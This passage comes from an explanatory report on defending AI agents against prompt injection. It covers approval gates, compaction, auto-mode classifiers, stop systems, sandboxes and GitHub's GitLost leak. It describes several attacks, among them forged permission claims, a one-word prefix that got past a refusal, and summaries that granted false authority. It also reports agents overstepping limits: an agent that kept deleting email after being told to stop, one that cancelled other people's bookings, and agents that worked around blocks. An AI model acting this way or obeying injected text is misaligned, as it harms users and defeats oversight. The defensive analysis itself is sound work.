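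The plan therefore has to come from the standing instruction alone. This has the advantage that the same program can serve every ticket. A model can write it once, and the developer can review and test it and prevent further changes, much as the smart-home system turned each reminder into a program in advance.

However, a single program for all tickets needs branches for cases such as refunds, complaints and lost parcels, and the ticket's text helps determine which branch runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *branch steering*. CaMeL permits it because the attacker can only select among steps already in the program. If one branch pays refunds, an attacker may be able to trigger it with a ticket. The condition for that branch should depend on something the ticket can't alter, such as a warehouse record that the returned item has arrived.

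Some tickets also contain instructions that the agent should carry out, such as "Please cancel my order". These come from strangers in untrusted text, but a support agent that ignored them all would be useless. Wang and colleagues reviewed attacks and defences and found that most tasks in existing benchmarks are fully specified by the user's prompt, which favours defences that suppress outside content. They built a benchmark of tasks that depend on what the agent reads and tried eight defences on it. None was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Some refused so early that the agent became unusable for complex tasks, and some cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent.

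For routine requests, the shop can return to the action selector. The developer lists what a customer may ask for, the quarantined model matches the ticket to an item on the list, and code checks that the customer has logged in and owns the order. The agent then carries out the customer's request, but the shop has already decided which requests to accept and from whom.

Open-ended instructions need a more flexible method. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), a user asks an agent to install software by following the steps in an online post. The planning model receives only a reference to each untrusted value and has to *endorse* the value before using it. In one run, the system refused the first attempt to endorse a command because it required a capability the planner had not declared. It accepted the second attempt because the command was a standard operation. In another run,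 the post misspelt the address of a well-known project, and the agent used the correct address, which the model already knew. The support agent couldn't check a customer's new postal address this way, because the model wouldn't already know it.

An agent can also ask its user to endorse a value, though the user may not be available if the agent is triggered at night. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) instructs its agent to fulfil requests while asking the user as rarely as possible.

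The wording of the standing instruction also matters. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents email threads containing both an authorized internal task and an unauthorized request to write to an outsider. When the user's instruction only described what the agent could do, GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the instruction added that external messages needed the user's approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. The shop should therefore state what its agent must not do rather than rely on the model to infer it.

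### Relative security

Benchmarks can reveal flaws in a defence but cannot prove that it works, however many attacks it withstands. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines security in a way that allows for proof. The obvious definition, *noninterference*, is too strict for a useful agent because it requires that nothing an attacker receives depends on private data. The support agent reads private records to tell customers when their parcels will arrive, and a customer may be an attacker.

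Dongol instead compares the agent with a *reference agent*, which has the same plan and the same monitor on its tools but a model that never obeys untrusted content. A *leak* is a pair of possible secrets that an attacker can tell apart from what they receive. The agent is *relatively secure* if

leaks of the real agent ⊆ leaks of the reference agent

so that an injection reveals nothing the attacker couldn't have learned from an agent that ignores injections. If an injection makes the support agent send the writer's own delivery date, this is no new leak, because an ordinary question would have produced the same answer. Sending another customer's address is a new leak, because the reference agent would never do it.

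The main result, the *fence theorem*, is that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if a monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. The proof, which a computer has checked, assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, that the timing of the model's obedience doesn't depend on the secrets, and that all tool calls pass through the monitor. It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing or any refusals.

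For an event-started agent, the first untrusted content is usually the trigger itself, so tool restrictions have to be in place before the model's first call. The shop's agent can do this by removing the model's email and lookup tools and having ordinary code look up the order, set the label and save the draft. The agent needs its tools back for the next ticket, but Dongol shows that restoring them is safe only in a fresh session, because the old context still contains the previous ticket. An agent that handles every event in one long conversation, as OpenClaw's heartbeat does by default, would not meet this condition.

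The theory doesn't apply to agents whose model chooses every tool call, such as ordinary coding agents, because they have no fixed plan to give a reference agent. It also covers only leaks, so an agent that applies the wrong label can still count as secure. A monitor that denies every call also passes, since the reference agent is equally useless.

The definition can also be lenient. Suppose the support agent tells anyone who asks whether a guess at a customer's postcode is correct, and an injection makes it reveal the whole postcode. For any two postcodes, some guess would tell them apart, so the reference agent already has every leak that the injection causes. The real agent therefore counts as relatively secure, even though the attacker has learned in one message what might otherwise take thousands of guesses. Dongol defines a stricter version, *uniform* relative security, that rules this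 out.

### Whether agents will always fall for some injections

Relative security concerns what an injection can reveal. The argument of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian that agents may always fall for some injections concerns whether an action is appropriate. Suppose a ticket says that an employee approved a refund by phone, and the agent has the same information whether or not this is true. If it pays the refund with probability p, then

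P(pays when the claim is false) + P(refuses when the claim is true) = p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of these errors therefore has a probability of 50% or more. A better model can't avoid this, because it receives the same input in both cases.

The theorem is sound, but it assumes that such a pair of cases exists, and the researchers acknowledge that this may not be true in every deployment. If the shop logs phone approvals and the agent can check the log, it can tell the two cases apart. The researchers expect such ambiguity to become more common as agents grow more autonomous, which is plausible but not part of the proof. A fence is also subject to the trade-off, because it sets p to zero for the tools it withdraws.

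The researchers also tested how easily false claims mislead current models. An attacking model wrote emails to an assistant whose user had asked only for tasks such as summaries, and revised the emails after each failure. It got the assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to send an unauthorized email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unoptimized emails. The same emails worked on GPT-5.4 in 63% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 93%.

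This is strong evidence that models judge such claims poorly, but weaker evidence for the impossibility argument. The most common tactic was to claim falsely that the user had given permission. A harness has a record of which messages the user sent, so ordinary code could often have distinguished real permission from false even though the model did not. The theorem applies to claims that no available record can settle, and the experiment doesn't show how common those are.

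For those claims, the shop has to weigh the harm from each kind of error. If 2% of the customers who mention a phone approval are lying, paying everyone wastes 2% of the refunds, while refusing everyone turns away 98 honest customers in every hundred. The share of liars may rise, because more people will lie once they learn that it works. The shop might accept an unverified claim for a $5 voucher and require a record of the approval for a $500 refund.

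## Asking a person again during a run, and stopping it

When no record shows whether an action is authorized, the harness can ask someone who knows. An *approval gate* pauses a run until a person allows a particular action. The shop's agent might label tickets by itself, while the harness holds every refund over $50 until an employee approves it.

When the model outputs a tool call, the harness checks it against rules written in ordinary code. If the rules require approval, the harness stores the call with all its arguments and shows it to the person. If the person agrees, the harness runs the stored call. If not, it gives the model a refusal in place of a result. The decision should cover only that call. If an employee approves a $60 refund and the model then outputs a call for $600, or for a different account, the harness has to request approval again. It should also accept each approval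 only once, so that it doesn't pay the same refund twice. Approving a whole run before it starts is a much cruder check, and the GitInject tests found that it leaves the agent as vulnerable as before.

An easier method is to tell the model in its prompt to confirm before acting, as OpenClaw does for new scheduled jobs. The model's output then determines whether anyone is asked to confirm and whether the answer counts as permission.

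### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost hundreds of emails when an OpenClaw agent deleted them without her approval. In her posts, which Willison (2026) quotes, Yue says she had asked the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to".

A screenshot shows Yue using her phone to try to stop the agent. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands. She ended the run by rushing to her Mac mini and killing the processes there, according to HackerNoon's *Your agent doesn't need to be malicious to ruin your day*.

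Yue blames *compaction*, in which the harness replaces a long conversation with a model-written summary. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and, she says, "it lost my original instruction". One of the agent's later commands still referred to a list of emails to keep, so the agent seems to have retained the task but lost the restriction on it.

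This explanation fits the events, but Yue didn't present it as complete. She had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and in a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* she wrote that she might have missed one and hadn't figured that part out. Losing the instruction explains why nothing stopped the agent from acting, but it doesn't fully explain why the agent started deleting emails when she had asked it for suggestions.

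An approval gate would have held the first deletion whatever the summary contained, because the gate's rules are in the harness's settings, not in the conversation. But the gate would have had to cover shell commands, because the agent worked on the mailbox through a command-line program. A rule that applied only to a dedicated email tool would have missed the deletion.

### Permission after compaction

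Compaction can also add permission the user never gave. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studied software that decides what an agent may do by reading the user's request. In one such system, Progent, a model turns the request into a list of permitted tools and arguments, which ordinary code then enforces. This can spare the user many approval prompts, but it relies on the latest user message containing the user's own words.

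The researchers recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and in every one the harness inserted the model's summary as a user message. Suppose a user asks a banking agent about last month's spending, and one of the transactions contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user's request doesn't require one. If the compaction summary then lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, Progent can treat this as the user's request and allow the payment.

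In the most telling experiment, the user gives the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice comes from an attacker and states a different account number, but contains no instructions. The session is then compacted into a summary, and the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent. When Progent's rules were based on the summary, they allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model writing the rules and 59% with a newer one. Rules based on the user's own messages never allowed it. Under the rules from the summary, an agent running on GPT-5.4 mini paid the attacker in 33 of 80 sessions.

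The models that wrote the summaries were good at flagging planted instructions. Two recent ones flagged the attacker's account in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. But they rarely flagged an account number presented as ordinary data, and Fei and colleagues prove that no improvement in the summaries can fully solve this. If a system sees only text, with nothing to show who wrote it, then

P(allows a genuine record) − P(allows a forged record) ≤ TV

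where TV is again the total variation distance, now between what the system reads when the record is genuine and when it is forged. If the forger copies the usual format perfectly, TV is zero, and the system must accept forgeries exactly as often as it accepts real records.

Their remedy gives the agent and the authorizing software different inputs. The harness signs each user message when it arrives, using the same kind of code that authenticates webhooks, and preserves the exact text through compaction. The agent can still read the summary, but Progent reads only the signed messages. If one is missing, altered or out of order, Progent permits nothing. Without the check for missing messages, an attacker could remove a cancellation. The table shows the results for 40 sessions under attack.

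| What Progent reads | What the agent reads | Attacks completed | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary, as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Signed messages | Summary, as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| Signed messages | Summary, as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| Signed messages | Signed messages only | 1 | 26 |
| Original request | Full conversation, never compacted | 2 | 27 |

The one attack in the fourth row had also succeeded without compaction, so compaction didn't cause it. These are replayed benchmark sessions with an old model, GPT-4o mini, as the agent. The researchers also changed Progent to write new rules for each request. It normally writes them once per session, which protects them from later summaries, but the agent then completed only 12% of second tasks, compared with 68% when the rules were rewritten for each request.

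Signed messages would have kept Yue's instruction "don't action until I tell you to" intact, but a model would still have had to turn it into a rule. Without such a rule, compaction can directly contradict an instruction to ask. In the researchers' live sessions, every summary that Claude Code inserted also included an instruction for the agent to continue "without asking the user any further questions".

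OpenAI has already changed Codex in this direction. Since October 15, the model that reviews Codex's actions has treated summaries as the assistant's words. When Fei and colleagues altered a saved summary to include a pending payment to an attacker, the old version approved 5 of 33 such payments and the new one approved none.

### How carefully people read prompts

Even an approval gate that works perfectly depends on the person answering it. Claude Code originally asked before every file edit and shell command. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

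Most commands are harmless and even a careful user would accept them, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

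The testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these prompts with an automatic check. But the decline within sessions is hard to explain by the artificial setting alone. *Approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows, would produce such a decline.

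People seem to pay more attention to larger questions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections are surely about quality rather than safety, but they show that users read the plans. But approving a plan can't replace approving exact actions, because one line of a plan may lead to dozens of different commands.

A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or turned off prompts about shell commands. Prompting users too often can therefore lead them to turn the checks off.

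### Letting software answer most prompts

Anthropic's replacement, *auto mode*, has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans since August 14, 2026. It sorts actions by what they could damage:

| Action | What happens in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching files | Runs without a check |
| Editing files inside the project | Runs without a check, since version control can undo it |
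| Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | A separate model, the *classifier*, allows or blocks them |
| Sending code or secrets to an outside service | The classifier should always block it |

The classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If the result is to block, it checks the same information again with written reasoning. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two steps together blocked 0.4%. At the lower rate, the 2,000-call run in the earlier example would have about eight needless interruptions.

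The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or anything its tools returned. Hostile text in a web page therefore can't reach it directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision. It also checks what a command would do, for example by examining a script the agent has just written. People asked to approve a command could use the same information, since a request to run "cleanup.py" doesn't show what the script deletes. Because the classifier relies on user messages to judge consent, it presumably needs Fei and colleagues' recommended protection against summaries.

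The classifier also makes mistakes. In an early test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, it let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly counted it as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. As in the calendar attacks on Gemini, the hard part is establishing what a genuine message authorizes.

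In the study with paid testers, auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands. It caught 800 that the testers approved and missed six that they refused. If both had checked every command, they would have caught 943, so for routine commands the human check would have added less than one percentage point to the classifier's rate.

Evidence from real use points the same way but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, a model graded the sessions, and people who choose manual approval may be doing different work. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems, where someone checking one command carefully may well do better than the average tester.

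When the classifier blocks an action, the model gets a refusal and an instruction to find a safer way and not work around the block. The model can ignore this instruction, and Claude's unintended actions on real websites often began with such a workaround. The harness therefore also counts refusals. After three in a row or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

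### Which actions deserve a prompt

Asking is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents exceeds the cost of the interruption:

d × p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the person should refuse the action, L is the loss if it goes ahead, d is the chance that the person notices, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose one call in a thousand would cause $5,000 of damage, and each prompt takes 30 seconds of a developer's time, worth 50 cents. At the testers' early detection rate of 17%, a prompt prevents an expected loss of 85 cents and is worth its cost. Unnecessary prompts make the necessary ones less valuable by lowering that rate. At the 5% rate after 50 prompts, a prompt prevents an expected loss of only 25 cents and isn't worth its cost.

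The loss depends greatly on whether someone can undo the action. On Anthropic's 0-to-10 harm scale, a reversible change to the user's own working files, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scores 10. Irreversible calls were rare in Anthropic's earlier sample, so a gate limited to them would produce few enough prompts for a person to read each one properly, even in a long run. Deciding which calls to include is harder, partly because small actions add up. Deleting several hundred old emails warrants a prompt even though deleting one hardly does, so the gate should count repeated actions or prompt the user about the whole batch.

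Cost is easier to handle with fixed limits. The shop can set one limit for single refunds and another for the daily total, so the agent can't avoid the first by splitting a large refund into small ones.

An action that affects other people needs more care than the potential harm to the user alone suggests. In an example from Anthropic, a user on a shared computing cluster says "cancel my job", and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, which might belong to a colleague. In August, Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent that had found it could cancel other people's reservations in a gym's booking system. It tried this on the person at the top of a waiting list, and the cancellation went through, moving its user from fourth place to third.

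Asking the user to confirm might not have prevented that, because the user stood to benefit and the person who lost their place had no say. The harness should refuse outright any action that no user has the right to authorize. Chase's review pattern, in which a person approves or edits a draft, suits actions the user has the right to take, such as sending an email in their own name.

### Stopping a run

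A person may realise that something is wrong only after approving it, or without ever being asked, so they need a way to end the run that is separate from the conversation. Yue's "STOP OPENCLAW" message was, at best, more text for the model to take into account. Killing the processes worked because it didn't depend on the model's output. A stop button should likewise make the harness refuse to call the model or run its tools, and it should work from the phone if the owner gives instructions there.

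Large organisations have to stop many jobs at once. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks model jobs across the company's research computers and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the job's model. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions. OpenAI aims to make it immediate.

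If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. An outage can therefore interrupt a lot of legitimate research, but an attacker can't free a job by disabling the system that would stop it. Control Room now covers all of OpenAI's research jobs with frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public products have separate shutdown procedures.

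Thirty-five seconds is fast for a company with so many jobs, but an agent that makes a tool call every five seconds could make seven more calls in that time. The measurement also starts at the decision to intervene, so it doesn't include the time needed to notice the problem.

Halting the model also doesn't necessarily halt what it has started. One of the commands in Yue's screenshot had a comment about looping until everything old was gone. If a command like that contains the loop itself, it can keep deleting email without further output from the model. A complete halt has to end running commands, clear queued actions and stop any helper agents. It also has to suspend the agent's timers, or a scheduled check could restart it half an hour later with the same task in its notes.

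Developers who use a model over the internet have to handle part of stopping a run themselves. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the developer's application receives an error when OpenAI's system blocks a request. The application should then stop sending out actions for that conversation, keep the records and not retry automatically. Programs commonly retry failed requests, but doing so here would mean trying to restart the run that OpenAI had just stopped.

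OpenAI can stop a conversation automatically only if it can recognise that successive requests belong together, for instance because its servers handle the compaction. For other requests through the same interface, OpenAI can alert the developer but doesn't stop the conversation. Its older Chat Completions interface isn't covered at all. An agent whose harness resends the whole history each time may therefore need its own stop control.

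A sudden stop can also do damage. If the shop's agent has paid a refund but not yet recorded it, the next run may pay it again. The harness should log each call that finishes and, where possible, complete or undo a short operation before stopping. But it is better to stop a mass deletion at once and sort out the half-finished work afterwards. Before anyone restarts the agent, a person should check the log and cancel any approvals left over from the halted run, because whoever gave them didn't know that something had gone wrong.

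## Sandboxes and restricted permissions for tools

A *sandbox* enforces limits on which files, network addresses and credentials an agent's tools can reach. It applies from the first tool call, whether or not anyone is watching. This matters because a stop control helps only after someone has noticed a problem, and until then a misled agent can do whatever its tools permit.

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, advises security teams to assume that an attacker will eventually mislead the model and to limit the damage in advance. McKerchar compares this to a change about a decade ago, when companies stopped trying to keep out all malicious software and began to restrict what it could do once inside.

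Software outside the model has to enforce the limits. If a prompt tells the agent not to open private files, hostile text can cause the model to make an exception. An operating system can block access to those files whatever the model outputs. The agent must also be unable to change the software that enforces the limits. For example, GitHub's setup program drops its own permission to change the network rules before it launches the agent.

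### Files and processes

A *container* gives a program its own view of a computer's files, so a developer can leave out whatever the job doesn't need. Leaving files out is difficult with coding agents, which often break when compilers, scripts and other tools aren't in their usual places. GitHub gives the agent read-only access to the machine's files, hides selected folders by covering them with empty ones, and lets the agent write only where its job requires. A misled agent can still ruin the files it's allowed to change.

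Containers also separate running programs. In an ordinary GitHub workflow, all the programs in a job share one environment, and an agent with a command line could search the others' settings for passwords and access keys. A container hides those programs from the agent. But all the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can break the separation they provide. A virtual machine gives stronger separation because it has its own kernel. GitHub already runs each workflow in a virtual machine. Since the general release of GitHub Agentic Workflows on October 28, maintainers can also put the agent in its own small virtual machine (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*).

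### Network addresses

Developers control where an agent can send data by routing its traffic through a *proxy*, a program that checks each destination against a list of allowed domains. If the agent follows hostile text and tries to upload a file to an attacker's website, the proxy blocks the connection.

The list restricts where data goes but not what happens to it there. If an allowed site lets anyone open an account and upload files, the attacker can have an account too. McKerchar suggests also scanning outgoing traffic for text that looks like a key and for unusually large uploads. This would catch careless leaks, but an agent could evade it by rewording or encoding the data. A short list also rules out some jobs, such as open-ended research on the web.

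### Credentials

A *scoped token* is a credential that permits only certain operations on certain resources. Its scope can be wider than its owner expects. haulos' *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* points out that restricting a GitHub App's credentials to chosen repositories doesn't limit its access to public ones. A personal access token, the easiest kind of credential to set up, can let an agent create a new public repository and copy private files into it.

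In June, GitHub removed one reason to use personal tokens by letting organisations pay for the agent's model directly (*Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token*, 2026). Individual users' spending budgets don't apply to these payments, so the organisation has to set limits elsewhere.

Keeping credentials out of the agent's container is safer still. The agent sends a request without a key, and a separate program adds the key and passes the request on. But if the agent can write any request, an attacker could mislead it into addressing one to the attacker's server, and the program would add the key to that too. McKerchar therefore recommends *sealed* tools for the most sensitive services. The developer fixes the address and format of the request, and the agent can only choose the tool and fill in a few values.

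In the online shop from the earlier example, a sealed refund tool might accept an order number and an amount. The agent could never leak the payment company's key, but it could refund the wrong order, so the shop would still need its approval rules and daily limit.

### Spending and time

Limits on spending and time restrict the length of a run. GitHub caps each run at $10 but warns that the running totals behind the cap are estimates. The cap also doesn't limit total spending across runs, so an agent that wakes every half hour could spend $480 a day without exceeding it. GitHub's draft *AI Credits Specification* therefore adds a daily guardrail.

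Kruczek, who writes a newsletter series on GitHub's Copilot products, reports that each Copilot cloud agent session ends after 59 minutes and cannot be extended. At five seconds per tool call, that allows about 700 calls. In its agentic workflows, GitHub also runs only one agent job at a time for each AI engine, so a burst of triggers doesn't start many runs at once.

Limits on an agent's time and spending work well against loops and runaway costs but do little to prevent leaks, because an agent can publish a file in a few seconds for a few cents.

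### How GitHub contains a run

GitHub Agentic Workflows combines most of these boundaries. For example, when a workflow that labels new issues and replies with a comment receives an event that passes the pre-activation checks, it runs in separate stages. No stage has both a model and permission to change the repository.

| Stage | Uses a model | Can change the repository |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Yes | No |
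| Threat detection | Yes | No |
| Write jobs | No | Yes, but only in ways the maintainers have declared |

In the first stage, the agent runs in a container whose web traffic must pass through a proxy with a list of allowed domains. Another proxy holds the key for the model, and a gateway holds the keys for the agent's other tools. The agent can read the repository. When the model outputs a call to post a comment, a tool server checks the format of the request and, instead of posting the comment, adds the request to a file of proposed changes, which GitHub calls *safe outputs*.

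When the agent has finished, GitHub passes the file of requests to the later stages. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, forbids sending these requests any other way, such as over a network connection or through a shared folder. Even if an attacker fully controls the agent, the agent can therefore only propose changes.

Ordinary code then filters the proposals. It rejects any kind of change that the maintainers haven't declared and limits the number of each kind, such as three pull requests per run. It also removes suspicious web addresses and text that looks like a password or key. A separate model checks the proposals for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. If it detects a threat, the workflow fails and GitHub makes none of the changes.

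If the proposals pass, separate jobs carry them out with narrow permissions. The job that posts comments can write to issues but can't change code. Rojas notes that maintainers can require a person to review the proposals before any write job runs. They can also use a preview mode that shows the changes without making them.

The model that checks the proposals is probably the weakest of these barriers. By default it comes from the same provider as the agent, and it receives the agent's original prompt and output, so hostile text can reach it too. Anthropic's auto mode avoids some of this risk by withholding tool results from its classifier. But GitHub's checking model has no write permissions and can only pass or block proposals, so misleading it helps an attacker only if the agent has already proposed something harmful. Maintainers can also add conventional scanners that search for credentials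 or known flaws in code.

GitHub also separates the notes that agents save between runs, storing them on different branches according to how far each run's settings restrict untrusted content. A run that is open to strangers' posts therefore can't write to the notes of a more restricted one. Cline's two workflows shared a cache without this separation.

### What the design assumes

GitHub assumes that the hardware, kernel and container software work correctly. It also trusts the firewall, the proxy that handles model traffic and the gateway that starts the tools. It excludes *covert channels*, in which an agent hides information in behaviour that is otherwise permitted. For example, a series of the shop's labels could spell out a card number.

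The maintainers also have to configure the workflow properly. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) warns that the protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. In GitHub's strict mode, which is on by default, a workflow won't compile if it gives the agent write permissions or allows domains by wildcard. But anyone who can change the workflow's source can remove its limits, so GitHub recommends code review and protected branches.

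GitHub acknowledges that even when everything is set up correctly, an agent may stay within every limit and still produce content that looks legitimate but is inappropriate in context. GitLost is a serious example.

### GitLost

Noma Security ran the GitLost test on its own repositories and published it in July 2026. The test used a public issue to request the contents of README files in several repositories. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the agent looked in one private and two public repositories. One of the public repositories had no README, and the agent posted the README files from the private repository and the other public one in its public reply.

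The agent stayed within its restrictions. The workflow's settings gave it access to the private repository. The list of allowed domains made no difference because the agent sent nothing to an outside website. It posted its reply as a comment, a type of output the workflow had declared, on the issue it was supposed to answer. A scanner for passwords and keys would probably have found nothing, since a README is usually ordinary prose.

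GitHub had considered attacks across repositories, but the examples in its specification involve an agent writing to a repository it shouldn't touch, such as by opening an issue in a private one. In GitLost, the agent wrote where it was supposed to, and the harm came from what it had read elsewhere.

The model's own resistance was the only remaining safeguard. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that GitHub Copilot refused the hostile instruction when it stood alone. It complied when the researchers put the word "Additionally" in front, apparently because the instruction now looked like part of the existing task. An operating system would keep a blocked file closed however the request was worded.

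The case also shows what limits on the number of writes can and can't do. If a run can make at most nᵢ changes of kind i, and the worst change of that kind does harm Lᵢ, then the total harm from its changes is at most

H = n₁L₁ + n₂L₂ + …

GitHub's limits control the n's. L is small for a label, whatever the agent has read, but for a public comment it depends on the most sensitive thing the agent can read, because a single comment can hold a whole file. Limiting this workflow to one comment per run therefore wouldn't have helped, but removing its access to private repositories would have reduced L to almost nothing.

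### Who was responsible

Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. It told GitHub before publishing and proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. As of early July, GitHub hadn't added the note or answered questions from the news site The Register, which interviewed Levi for Noma's side. Kiteworks says in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* that GitHub later updated its documentation, but Kiteworks sells security software and doesn't link to the change.

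It seems fair to call this a misconfiguration, because GitHub had already advised maintainers in its published guidance to give agents as few permissions as possible. But the product also accepted a workflow that answered public issues and could read private repositories, a combination that ordinary code could have detected and refused. GitHub's October release added *enclaves*, which Rojas says are designed to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. It is unclear whether GitLost prompted them.

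Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), argues that private repositories were safe only while every reader was a human employee. Once an agent can read them, Malhotra says, their contents are "one well-crafted issue away from public". This describes Noma's workflow well, but it overstates the risk for an agent that never reads outsiders' text or can't publish anything.

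Agents have also published private material outside such tests. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports a leak that affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

GitLost resembled an attack from May 2025, in which Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner found that a malicious issue in a public repository could make an agent reveal private information about its user. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison called the combination that made this possible the *lethal trifecta*: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. Noma's research lead applies the term to GitLost in *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*. An agent that lacks any one of the three can't leak private data to an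 attacker in this way.

The trifecta concerns only data theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* extends the idea to other kinds of harm. As McKerchar summarises it, an agent should do at most two of the following:

- process untrusted input;
- access sensitive systems;
- change anything outside itself.

Suppose a home assistant reads calendar invitations and controls the windows, but has no private data. It lacks one part of the trifecta, but it fails the Rule of Two because the windows are a sensitive system that it can change. The attack on Gemini used a calendar invitation to make an assistant open someone's windows, so the Rule of Two, which is broader, is the better test for agents that do more than handle information.

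Developers can apply the rule to a list of permissions before an unattended agent runs. The table compares the GitLost workflow with a sample workflow from GitHub's documentation that reads recent activity in one repository each day and opens an issue summarizing it. The comparison assumes that the repository is public.

| Property | Daily summary | GitLost workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Processes untrusted input | Yes, public issues and comments | Yes, a public issue |
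| Accesses sensitive systems | No, everything it can read is public | Yes, private repositories |
| Makes outside changes | Yes, opens an issue | Yes, posts a comment |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

A stranger could still make the daily summary misleading, but couldn't use it to get anything secret. Noma's workflow would also pass if its access covered only the public repository. It could still answer most issues, so in this case the restriction would make it only slightly less useful.

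The test should cover everything a piece of text can reach. Suppose one agent reads strangers' issues and writes notes about them, and another reads those notes, searches private repositories and posts replies. Each agent might seem to pass the test on its own, because the second never receives an issue directly. But hostile text can reach it through the notes, so together the agents recreate GitLost. The same applies to a single agent that does both jobs in separate runs with shared memory.

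### Agents that need all three

McKerchar recommends the rule but points out that many useful agents need all three properties, and that trial projects often fail because companies restrict their agents too much. An email assistant, for example, has to read private mail, much of it from strangers, and can do only part of its job if it can't send anything.

This is a good argument against treating the rule as a ban. But a property can often be narrowed instead of removed. The assistant could send messages only to its owner, or hold messages to other people as drafts. The shop's agent could use a sealed tool that sends parcel updates only to the address on the order. Either change leaves an attacker with far less to gain.

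Another option is to separate the properties within a single job, as the dual LLM design does. For example, a quarantined model with no tools reads a stranger's email and returns only a proposed meeting date, and a second model checks the date against the private calendar. McKerchar notes that no mainstream harness had adopted this design or CaMeL, so for now most developers would have to build the separation themselves.

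If neither approach works, the agent shouldn't run unattended. A person can approve the actions that would complete the combination, ideally few enough that they can read each request properly. Developers can therefore use the rule to decide where to require approval. Its main weakness is that it treats all private data and all outside changes alike, so developers can't use it to decide how much protection a particular action deserves.

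### Default sandboxes in coding agents

Many people use coding agents on their own computers, where the agent may be able to reach personal files and saved passwords as well as the project. Most harnesses include some kind of sandbox, but according to McKerchar (2026), it is usually off by default.

| Agent | Available boundary | On by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the user's computer | Kernel-level rules for files and network access | No |
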